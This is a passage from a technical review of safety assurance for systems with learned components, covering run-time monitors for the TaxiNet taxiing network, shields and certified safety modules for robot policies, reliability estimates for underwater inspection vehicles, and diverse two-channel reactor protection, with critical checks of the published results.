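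The analysed network's performance depended strongly on the time of day. It had learned only from images taken at 9 a.m. It worked well in the morning and better around noon, but its performance dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. A test set from the same morning would not have shown this drop.

He and Schumann turned such findings into rules for a run-time monitor. One rule allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., although performance began to fall half an hour before that cutoff. Others check the brightness of the image or whether the estimates change abruptly. The monitor can also switch between two networks. One performs better overall but fails when there is dirt on certain parts of the lens, so the monitor switches to the other when it detects dirt there.

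Some of these rules provide little independent protection. One raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right edge and points further right for more than 10 seconds. But it takes the position and heading from the network, so it cannot detect when the network wrongly places the aircraft at the centre. Ten seconds may also be too long, because at 5 metres per second an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts almost 9 metres sideways in that time.

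A second group, working with Boeing, applied an open-source toolkit called VerifAI to TaxiNet. VerifAI samples scenes from a range that engineers describe, runs them in a simulator and searches for ones in which the system breaks a safety requirement. The results also help train a monitor that recognises when conditions are outside the safe range. Some of the learning methods guarantee that the monitor will probably be wrong in only a small share of scenes. This guarantee applies to scenes drawn in the same way as the training scenes, so whether it holds at real airports depends on how well the simulator and the chosen range match them.

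### What certification guidance asks for

The DO-178C standard covers only conventional flight software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first usable guidance in 2021, for applications at Level 1, its lowest level of autonomy. An aircraft that taxis by itself goes beyond Level 1, but He and Schumann used the guidance to organise their analysis.

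Most of the objectives they list concern evidence gathered before deployment. Applicants should

- record the range of inputs and operating conditions that guided the choice of training and test data
- make sure that the data is correctly labelled
- give quantifiable guarantees of how well the network generalises to new data
- evaluate the trained network on a test set
- assess the safety of the whole system.

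Applicants should then decide whether this evidence is sufficient or whether the system needs further measures to reduce risk, such as run-time monitors. For TaxiNet, guaranteeing generalisation is the hardest of these objectives, because the confidence intervals cover only images like those already collected.

Monitors could also supply evidence from aircraft in service. An aircraft with Cofer's architecture estimates its position by GPS as well as by the network, so it could record every disagreement between the two, with the time and weather. Engineers could use these records to update the error table, after allowing for GPS errors. The records would contain few images from near the edge, though, because an aircraft that taxis well is rarely there. To show that the network misleads the controller in fewer than one in a thousand such images, engineers would need about 3,000 of them without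 an error, by the 3/p rule. Consecutive images from the same approach to the edge would not count as independent.

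## Robots with learned policies: proof where it succeeds, a shield where it does not

Some robots now follow written instructions using foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. No current verifier can handle networks of that size. Researchers have therefore split the robot's policy, the function that chooses its actions, so that only a small part needs verification. Where verification fails, a shield checks each action before the robot carries it out. The ACAS Xu hybrid has the same structure, with a lookup table in place of the shield.

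### Computing the safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. It treats the two as a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.

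An algorithm starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those in which no action is certain to keep the system inside the remaining set. The states that are left form the winning region W, from which the system can stay safe forever. In state s, the shield allows

{a : every state that the model allows after action a lies in W}.

Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw off 0 to 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres could make the tank overflow before the valve can close again, because three seconds at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

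A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second case, the learner may rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield must stay on after training because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

### Switching the shield off where the policy is safe

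In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and kept the best five for each. On the simpler task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for which each policy chose an unsafe action. A shield that checked every action prevented collisions but multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

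Corsi and colleagues therefore developed verification-guided shielding, which runs the shield only where the policy might be unsafe:

1. A tool called ε-ProVe divides the possible inputs into boxes and estimates by sampling which boxes are safe.
2. An exact verifier, Marabou, checks the boxes that seem safe and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, about 60,000 on the simpler task, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
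4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in an unsafe box.

On the simpler task, the shield was then active in 29% to 45% of steps, and computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded policy. On the more realistic task, computing time fell from between 4.4 and 4.8 times that of the unshielded policy to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. Marabou took about two hours per policy on the simpler task. The researchers did not run it on the more realistic task, where boxes were labelled "safe" from sampling alone.

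### What sampling can certify

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes ε-ProVe, which draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on each. The box counts as safe if every output satisfies the property, and as unsafe if every output violates it. If the results are mixed, ε-ProVe halves the box and tests each half, repeating until the boxes reach a minimum size.

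If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that all n samples miss the unsafe part is less than 0.995ⁿ. With 3,500 samples, this is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, so the chance of such a miss in any box stays small even across thousands of boxes. The calculation is the same as for failure-free demands. A certified box has passed a thorough test, but up to 0.5% of it may still be unsafe, so this is not formal verification in the strict sense.

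ε-ProVe gives more information than a plain "violated" verdict. On one ACAS Xu network that violates property 2, it certified 97.5% of the property's input region as safe in 27 seconds. A separate estimate from a million samples put the safe share at 99.3%.

### A small safety module behind a large model

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) apply this approach to robots that use foundation models. Their framework, FEARL, divides the policy into two networks. A large controller condenses the camera image and the instruction into 12 to 128 numbers, called the context. A small safety module, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, receives the context and the readings of dedicated safety sensors and chooses the action.

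The safety properties have the form

for all s in R and all z in [−1, 1]ᵈ: the module does not choose a forbidden action,

where s stands for the sensor readings, R for a dangerous range of readings and z for the context. For example, if the laser distances on the left are below 0.2 metres, the module must not turn left or drive forward, whatever the context.

The only assumption about the large model is that each number in the context lies between −1 and 1, which a tanh function at the controller's output enforces. The property therefore covers the resulting context even if the controller misinterprets the instruction or reports an object that does not exist. The safety sensors' readings, however, must be correct.

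The 2026 study uses ε-ProVe, which relies on sampling, without the exact check, so the guarantee covers nearly all of the volume of possible contexts instead of every z. In one version of the indoor task, three of the twelve context numbers encode which of three targets the instruction names. The few combinations that occur in practice fill almost none of the sampled volume, so they could all lie in the 0.5% that may be unsafe, whereas an exact proof would cover them.

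Corsi and colleagues derive a limit on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ × d × μ.

Here ρ is the unsafe share that the test allows (0.005), μ is the certified share of the input volume, and d measures how concentrated the robot's visits are on particular inputs. The value of d is 1 if visits are spread evenly over the volume, and at least 100 if the robot spends all its time in 1% of it. With d at 100 and the 78.9% certified for one indoor version, the limit is 0.005 × 100 × 0.789, or about 39%. The formula therefore supports a strong safety claim only if engineers also measure where the robot spends its time.

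### Three simulated tasks and one real robot

The researchers tested FEARL on three simulated tasks:

- **Playground:** an agent in a square arena moves to a coloured target. Four rules forbid it to move further towards an edge when it is close to that edge.
- **Indoor navigation:** a wheeled Stretch 2 robot drives to a target named in an instruction. Its safety sensor measures distances along 11 laser rays, and five rules forbid movements towards nearby obstacles. One version has a custom controller and the other uses SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.
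- **Outdoor navigation:** a four-legged Unitree GO2 walks to a target in a 16-metre square. Ten rules restrict forward and backward movement within 2 metres of the boundary.

The only baseline is the same policy without its shield.

| Task | Certified share | Success, without → with shield | Violations, without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
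| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

Even 300 episodes without a violation would support only a claim that the violation rate is below 1%. Replacing even a few actions can also reduce task success. In the SmolVLA result, the shield prevented violations in 2.7% of episodes, but success fell by 11.9 percentage points, so the shield must have caused failures in episodes that would otherwise have succeeded.

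It is unclear what the certified region adds during operation, because there is no test of a shield that is always on. Checking the indoor rules probably takes less computation than searching a list of boxes, since each rule compares a few distances with 0.2 metres. An always-on shield would also catch unsafe actions that sampling missed inside certified boxes. The certified share is still useful during development, because it shows how much of the input space the module handles without the shield.

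The researchers then ran a version of the indoor policy on a real Stretch 2, in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot never collided in 18 episodes. Without it, the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes, which corresponds to 5 of 18. If the shield made no difference, the chance of all five collisions falling in the unshielded group would be only about 2%. This is good evidence that the shield helped, but 18 episodes without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

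For this robot, ε-ProVe used only 100 samples per box. Corsi and colleagues state 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. But by Marzari's formula, 100 samples give about 39% confidence (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) even for a single box, and reaching 97.6% would take about 745. The certified share of 77.1% for the real robot is therefore much weaker evidence than the shares in the table.

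### Gaps in the sensors and the rules

When the real robot's laser receives no valid return along a ray, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres. A reflective surface can therefore be recorded as open space, as happened with the racing car, and neither the certified module nor the shield would react. The laser can also miss thin obstacles because its rays are 18 degrees apart. At 20 centimetres, a table leg less than 6 centimetres thick can stand between two of them.

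The software also averages three to five scans, taken about a tenth of a second apart. With five scans, the readings are on average 0.2 seconds old. At its top speed of 0.25 metres per second, the simulated robot would be 5 centimetres closer to an obstacle than the averaged reading indicates, which is a quarter of the 20-centimetre margin.

Using separate sensors did help in one failure. When the tracking system gave the robot a wrong position, the robot lost its way to the target but still avoided obstacles, because the shield uses only the laser.

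The outdoor rules have a gap that better sensors would not close. Near a boundary, they forbid walking forward only if the robot is facing within 45 degrees of directly towards the boundary. At 46 degrees, the robot may walk forward, and it then approaches the boundary at about 70% of its walking speed. Away from the corners, it could leave the area without breaking any of the ten rules. The policy did not do this in the tests, but neither the certification nor the shield rules it out. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

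### Verifying a certificate during operation

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, move part of the verification into operation. They start from a certificate, a function B of the system's state whose values show that the system stays safe. Their type of certificate, a control barrier function, must meet three conditions:

- B ≥ 0 in every starting state
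- B < 0 in every unsafe state
- wherever B ≥ 0, its rate of change is at least −α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall only slowly when it is close to zero, and not at all when it reaches zero. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never becomes unsafe. For the braking vehicle, the gap minus the braking distance, gap − v²/10, is such a function.

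For complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as B, but they must then verify the conditions over the whole state space. Henzinger and colleagues check them only where the system could soon go. At each step, their monitor works as follows:

1. It computes a cone that contains every state the system could reach within a set horizon, given a model of its motion and the limits on the controller's commands.
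2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the system carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe state in the cone for a point where B = 0.
4. Around that point, it finds the region in which the same ReLU units are active. B is linear there, so checking the conditions means solving linear inequalities. The monitor then checks neighbouring regions, as far as the cone extends.
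5. If any check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe.

Suppose the system needs h seconds of warning and the monitor observes it every ε seconds. Each check must finish within ε seconds and look h + 2ε seconds ahead, because the system keeps moving during the calculation and until the next result arrives. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the system's path for the next h seconds. The third condition depends on the controller's command, which is not available to the monitor. The check must therefore cover every permitted command, because the controller could issue an unsafe one even if others are safe.

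The test case is a simulated satellite that approaches another in orbit and must stay within a safe region. The researchers first tried to verify four certificates completely in advance. A network with two layers of 8 units passed in 50 seconds, and one with four layers passed in 253 seconds. A network with eight layers of 16 units was still undecided after two hours. A 16-layer network failed within 6 seconds.

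The monitor then ran on 323 simulated approaches. It raised no alarms for the two verified certificates. For the 16-layer network, it raised alarms in 5 approaches with a horizon of 4 seconds and in 181 with a horizon of 20 seconds. For the eight-layer network, whose verification was undecided, the counts at the same horizons were 5 and 164, but the published counts for this network leave out 17 of the 323 approaches at the longest horizon.

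An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, but the satellite was not necessarily about to become unsafe. A longer horizon gives earlier warning, but in this test it would have interrupted more than half of the approaches that used the 16-layer certificate.

Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, and the satellite's control interval is 100 milliseconds. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, and the average doesn't rule out individual checks that run too long.

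| | FEARL with its shield | Certificate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What the method guarantees | The next action obeys the rules, except possibly in a small part of the certified region | The certificate's conditions hold along the system's path, if the motion model is right |
| For how long | As long as the module and the rules stay the same | For the next h seconds, renewed at every step |
| Cost before deployment | 23 seconds to 55 minutes of analysis in the simulated tasks | No complete verification |
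| Cost during operation | A search of the boxes, and the shield outside the certified region | 2.5 to 10.4 milliseconds per step on average, at the horizons in the published table |
| Response to danger | The shield replaces the action | A separate fail-safe takes over |

If complete verification succeeds, as it did for the two smaller certificates, it gives a stronger result than the monitor because it covers every state in the model without a time limit. The monitor is most useful in cases like the eight-layer network, where verification takes too long. For the 16-layer network, engineers would do better to correct the certificate, and the monitor can help by supplying counterexamples for retraining.

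Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the region the certificate covers.

### Wrong models and missing safe actions

A common objection to shields is that their guarantee depends on a model. If the valve in the water tank can let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the model can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the real surroundings might do. But their game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the guarantee doesn't cover such behaviour. A ModelPlex monitor could detect it, but perhaps too late to keep the system safe.

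Goodall (2024) considers the assumptions of classical shields too restrictive for complex environments. The shield in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* uses an approximate model and gives probabilistic guarantees. Engineers using it do not need a model that covers every possibility, but they do need evidence that the approximation is accurate enough.

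Another objection is that a shield may find no safe action. A shield computed from a winning region avoids this if its model is right, because every state in the region has an action that stays inside it. Rules that engineers write by hand may not have this property. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore check before deployment that

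for every observation o and history h, there is an action a that satisfies all the rules.

They tested this on a robot with rules against collisions and against repeating a recent action in the same place. The second kind of rule keeps the robot from going back and forth until its time runs out, but it also leaves fewer permitted actions. In one setting, the shield found no permitted action in 336 of 500 episodes. In another, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the check showed that it could. By the 3/p rule, those 500 episodes support only a claim that it happens in fewer than 0.6% of episodes.

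With rules that passed the check, the shield reduced collisions from 1–4% to zero for four trained policies. For a policy that could not use the laser readings, collisions fell from 78% to 1%. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the robot's few laser rays missed, which the check cannot prevent.

FEARL's indoor rules would fail this check. If an obstacle is close on the left, the robot may not turn left or drive forward. If one is close on the right, it may not turn right or drive forward. In a narrow gap, both rules apply, and together they forbid all three of the robot's actions. Adding a command to stop would solve this for stationary obstacles.

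## Inspection robots: operating data fed back into verification

For the ACAS Xu hybrid and FEARL, researchers reported what share of the input space passes a check. That share does not show how often the system fails, because some inputs occur far more often than others. Researchers working on underwater robots use operating data to account for this, either by weighting the errors in each part of the input space by how often that part occurs in use, or by repeating a probabilistic verification during the mission with the event rates learned so far.

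The robots are autonomous underwater vehicles that inspect pipelines, power cables and the moorings of floating wind turbines. They work close to expensive equipment, and they must make many decisions alone because they have little contact with human operators.

### Weighting errors by use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed dividing a classifier's input space into m small cells. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to images and robots. Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

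λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Suppose there are three cells with frequencies 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and error probabilities 0, 0.001 and 0.1. Then

λ = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109.

The rarest cell contributes 92% of this. If the vehicle moves to a site where that cell's frequency is 0.05 and the first cell's is 0.86, the same network's error rate λ rises almost fivefold, to 0.00509.

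The frequency of a rare cell is also the hardest to estimate. If the 0.01 comes from 10 images in 1,000, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.018, and λ could be between 0.0006 and 0.0019 even if the other figures are exact.

As with TaxiNet, the error probabilities come from counting errors zone by zone, but here the zones are cells of the input space rather than positions of the aircraft. Each cell must be small enough for all inputs in it to have the same true label. Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a unit square. They chose a cell width of 0.004 based on the distances between differently labelled points, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

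The frequencies are estimated with kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded point with a smooth hill and adds up the hills. In the toy problem, each hill has a width of 0.2, or fifty cells, so a cell's estimated frequency depends mostly on points in other cells. The smoothing could therefore hide a small cluster of unusual inputs.

Each cell also needs a true label. Any recorded points in the cell supply it, and if their labels conflict, the researchers cautiously set λᵢ to 1. Empty cells are the most difficult. The network classifies random points from the cell, and its majority answer counts as correct, so the method finds no errors if the network is wrong throughout the cell. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network does very badly in some regions.

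Finally, the researchers estimate λᵢ by running the network on random points from the cell. When errors are rare, they use multilevel splitting, which breaks each one into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-million error might become six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, each of which takes far fewer samples to estimate.

Formal verification can replace this sampling. If a verifier proves that the network gives the right label throughout a cell, λᵢ is 0. If the proof covers only part of the cell, a cautious assessor would count the rest as misclassified. Dong and colleagues set λᵢ to the proved share instead, which must be a slip. Partial proofs hardly help for images, because images have many inputs. A cell with d inputs is a d-dimensional cube, and a proof for a cube 99% as wide covers 0.99^d of its volume. That is 98% for two inputs but only 0.004% for 1,000.

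### Comparing the estimates with ordinary tests

If a test set represents actual use, a network's error rate on it is already an unbiased estimate of λ, so the two figures should be close. The table compares them for networks that Dong and colleagues assessed. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 small photographs. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network.

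| Data and network | Error on test set | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Dong and colleagues consider their estimate more informative than the test error because it includes many more inputs around each recorded one. But some of the differences between the two are too large to be reassuring. Among the three point datasets, the gap is widest where data is sparse, as one would expect if the network's own predictions are used to judge it in empty cells. The MNIST estimates use all 70,000 images, including the 60,000 the network was trained on.

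On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, so it tests each photograph with random noise added to its pixels. The normally trained network performs poorly on these noisy images. If the camera rarely produces such noise, the test error better predicts performance in use.

The confidence limits also need checking. For the toy problem, the published estimate is 0.004891, with a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.004899. The stated formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate. A variance of 0.000004 gives a standard deviation of 0.002, so the limit should be about 0.0088. Either the listed variance is actually a standard deviation or the published limit is much too low.

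### The underwater vehicle's camera

The underwater study used a simulated vehicle in a model of a laboratory wave tank. The vehicle's network had to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and its docking cage. The training images came from a larger simulated pool.

Each image has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, far too many for a grid of cells. Dong and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into eight numbers and reconstruct it. They estimated the frequencies in this eight-dimensional space. To estimate the errors, they took a random sample of points in the space, turned each point back into an image, added small changes to the pixels and ran the classifier. They then averaged the error probabilities, weighted by frequency.

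The reconstructions keep the main object but blur the background, so the classifier was tested on images slightly different from what the camera sees. The researchers also removed images showing more than one object, so the assessment does not cover scenes with several objects, which a vehicle will often see near a crowded structure.

In the study, adversarial training lowered the overall λ of the vehicle's network, making it more reliable by that measure. But average precision, the usual detection score, fell from 91.7% to 85.4% on test images. For the docking cage it fell from 91.1% to 71.5%, which matters because the vehicle ends its mission by docking. A lower overall λ is therefore not enough to choose between the two networks. Engineers would need a separate estimate for each dangerous kind of error.

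In a similar study with a real ground robot, adversarial training lowered the average score for traffic signs from 98.8% to 80.1%, and for one-way signs from 99.0% to 52.0%. Dong and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The frequencies were fairly even in the underwater study, so weighting made little difference. It would matter more if the vehicle moved to a site with different objects or murkier water. Engineers could then update the frequencies from unlabelled new images, because the frequencies depend only on the images. Dong and colleagues suggest doing this during operation, with a detector for sudden changes. But images unlike any recorded before fall into empty cells, whose error probabilities would still need labels or an independent check.

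### Learning event rates during a mission

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probabilities in a Markov model before and during missions, using data from a real deployment of underwater vehicles. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) replaces single estimates with ranges.

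Its test case is a simulated mission to inspect six chains that anchor floating wind turbines. If marine growth hides a chain, the vehicle can clean it with a water jet. An attempt may succeed, fail, or damage the chain or the vehicle. After a failure, the vehicle can try again or move on. It must keep the probability of damage at or below 5% and the expected energy use within the remaining battery energy. It chooses a plan that cleans the most chains among those that meet both conditions.

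The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which each possible event has a rate. If success, failure and damage have rates c, f and d, the probability that an attempt ends in damage is

d / (c + f + d).

For events that happen regularly, such as failed attempts, Zhao and colleagues combine a prior rate λ₀ with n events observed in time t:

new rate = (t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

Here t₀ is the weight given to the prior, expressed as observation time. Experts may disagree about both λ₀ and t₀, so the method takes a range for each and computes the lowest and highest results. Suppose λ₀ is 0.01 to 0.03 failures a minute, t₀ is 50 to 100 minutes, and the vehicle then fails twice in 50 minutes. The lowest result is (100 × 0.01 + 2)/150 = 0.02 failures a minute, and the highest is (50 × 0.03 + 2)/100 = 0.035.

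### Events that have never happened

Damage is so rare that the vehicle will probably never observe it, which makes the estimated rate depend heavily on the prior. Experts can seldom justify a complete prior distribution, so Zhao and colleagues ask only for the probabilities that the rate lies in certain bands. They then find the lowest and highest expected rates among all priors that fit those probabilities. This extends conservative Bayesian inference, which normally gives only the pessimistic limit. The optimistic limit is useful for desirable events that have not yet happened, such as successfully cleaning a particular chain.

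Suppose experts give an 88% probability that the damage rate is below 10⁻⁸ a minute, 10% that it is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and 2% that it is higher. The study used similar bands. A high rate λ becomes less believable with every minute without damage, because the chance of surviving t minutes is e^(−λt). The 2% therefore adds at most about

0.02 × λe^(−λt) / 0.98

to the expected rate. This is largest at λ = 1/t, where it equals roughly 0.0075/t. After 1,000 minutes, the upper limit is about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is 750 times the rate that the experts are 88% sure of. Almost all of it comes from the 2% of doubt.

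More time without damage lowers the limit, but never below 10⁻⁸, because the 88% could all lie at rates just under 10⁻⁸, and no amount of damage-free time can rule that out. To support a lower rate, the experts would have to divide the lowest band further and justify a probability for each part.

### From ranges to a new plan

The ranges go into PRISM-PSY, a model checker that accepts intervals for the rates and returns intervals for the results. Take a success rate between 0.2 and 0.5 a minute, the failure rate of 0.02 to 0.035 from above, and a damage rate of up to 0.001. The worst case combines the highest damage rate with the lowest rates for the other two:

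0.001 / (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.001) ≈ 0.45% per attempt.

A plan with twelve attempts has a risk of 5.3%, which breaks the 5% rule. The risk calculated from the middle of each range would be only 1.6%, and the vehicle would accept the plan.

In the simulated mission, the vehicle changed its plan twice at the third chain because of new observations. It had eight plans to check, each cleaning this chain and a different subset of the remaining three. At first all eight met the requirements, and the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains. Its first attempt to clean the third chain failed, which used energy and lowered the estimated chance of success. The chosen plan no longer met the requirements, so the vehicle picked at random among the three best of the remaining seven. After a second failure, only five plans met the requirements. The vehicle chose the best of these and succeeded on its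 third attempt. By the time it reached the last chain, it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

The time these checks take depends mainly on the number of plans. Six chains give 2⁶ = 64 possible plans at the start and 32 at the second chain, and the checking time fell accordingly. Model checking took nearly all of that time, and learning the rates took very little. Zhao and colleagues consider the time reasonable for this mission. However, 20 chains would give about a million plans, so the vehicle would need a way to search them without checking each one.

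Zhao and colleagues prove that their ranges contain the expected rate under every permitted prior. They also call the ranges robust, in the sense that they contain the true values, but the theorems do not show this. In the example with two failures in 50 minutes, the observations alone are consistent with any rate from about 0.005 to 0.14 a minute, a much wider range than the calculated 0.02 to 0.035. The researchers' experiments show that a confident but wrong prior can take a long time to correct. A plan that passes the 5% check is therefore safe only if the priors are sound and the model includes every important event.

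### Can such systems have provable guarantees?

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that systems with learned components need. Three of them also developed the cell-based method. They make these arguments:

- Exact verifiers can handle only small networks or changes to a few inputs. Tools that compute bounds reach about 10,000 hidden units, but modern networks have millions.
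- Tests that aim to activate as many units as possible are a poor guide, because activating more units does not reliably expose more faults.
- Engineers can sometimes argue that conventional software is free of faults. For neural networks, failures are too easy to find.
- Real surroundings are too uncertain for a proof that failure is impossible.

The argument is convincing for large camera networks, but less convincing as a claim about all learned components. The collision avoidance networks had a lookup table as their specification, and researchers proved that the networks agreed with it over most of the input space. ModelPlex requires no proof about the network. These guarantees still depend on a model of the surroundings, so the last objection applies to them too.

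Bensalem and colleagues therefore aim for a statistical guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the error probability is at most ε. They propose that engineers first analyse and test the whole system, including how its parts interact, and then analyse the learned component by itself. The guarantees from the second step should carry over to the system.

For the second step, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a run-time monitor. It groups the network's recorded decisions by similarity and draws a box around each group in the space of the network's internal features. The monitor accepts a new decision if it falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if it falls in a box of wrong ones. One statistical guarantee would limit the error within each box, and another would limit the chance that a future input falls outside the boxes. They leave combining the two guarantees to future work.

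For 100 boxes, the combination would take about 76,000 correct decisions to show with 95% overall confidence that the error probability is at most 1% in every box, and therefore also for all accepted inputs together. At that confidence, the test of each box may have at most a 0.05% chance of wrongly passing a box that exceeds the 1% limit, which requires about 760 correct decisions in a row. The test images must be new, because the boxes were drawn around images already known to be decided correctly.

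By the 3/p rule, testing the monitored network as a whole would need only 300 accepted images for the same claim. The advantage of the separate limits is that the 1% limit still holds if the vehicle moves to a site where some boxes occur more often, provided the images within each box remain similar. The limit from the 300 images might not hold at the new site.

The first step then has to relate these errors to the mission. If a vehicle must recognise 100 objects and each has an independent 1% chance of misclassification, the chance of at least one error is 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an error probability of about 0.05% per object. Showing this by testing takes about 6,000 test objects without an error, even when the network is tested as a whole.

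Engineers also need to know which misclassifications lead to harm. Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to trace how misclassifying an object can bring the vehicle too close to equipment. They suggest human divers and remote operators as the benchmark for acceptable risk, but there is little data on how often these cause damage. Bensalem and colleagues add that a single overall error rate for the network is enough only if its errors are unrelated to other failures. If murky water hides an object from the camera and also disturbs the vehicle's position estimate, engineers need the error probability in murky water rather than the average over the mission.

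## A plant protection system with one channel that may be perfect

Shared causes of failure also matter when engineers add a backup system. Nuclear plants often do this for reactor protection, which shuts the reactor down when temperature, pressure or another measurement leaves the safe range. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much confidence a backup adds if it is so simple that it may contain no faults.

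The problem arose in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, or channels. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the channel was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of at most 10⁻³. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so a claim that its design has no faults is more believable. Either channel can shut the reactor down, so the system fails only if both channels fail.

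Littlewood and Rushby call the complex channel A and the simple one B. They assume both use software, and they leave out random hardware failures, which they consider smaller and better understood than design faults.

### Hard demands defeat both channels

Two channels with a pfd of 10⁻³ each do not support a claim of 10⁻⁶ for the system, because redundant software rarely fails independently. A demand that one team's software handles wrongly is often hard for another team's software too.

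Suppose 1% of demands are hard. On a hard demand, each channel has an independent 10% chance of failing, and neither fails on any other demand. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. The chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product of the two pfds.

The general formula is

P(both fail) = pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θA, θB),

where θA and θB are the chances that each channel fails on a given demand. The covariance measures how far these chances rise and fall together. In the example it is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly the whole risk. Engineers rarely know the covariance, and estimating it seems as hard as measuring the pfd of the whole system directly.

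A second channel can still help a great deal. Littlewood and Rushby cite Airbus flight control systems, which use diverse software and have flown for many years with apparently no critical failure. But such a record takes years of service to build up, and it does not show how much of the success comes from the diversity.

### Multiplying by the chance of a fault

The solution is to ask how likely channel B is to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it never fails, however long it is in use. Only failures that matter for safety count, so a perfect channel may still depart from some detail of its written requirements. The probability of not being perfect (pnp) is the chance that B contains a fault that could ever make it fail.

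B either has such a fault or does not. To give this a probability, Littlewood and Rushby (2009) suggest, in an earlier version of the paper, imagining all the programs that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem. The pnp is the chance that a program picked at random from these is imperfect.

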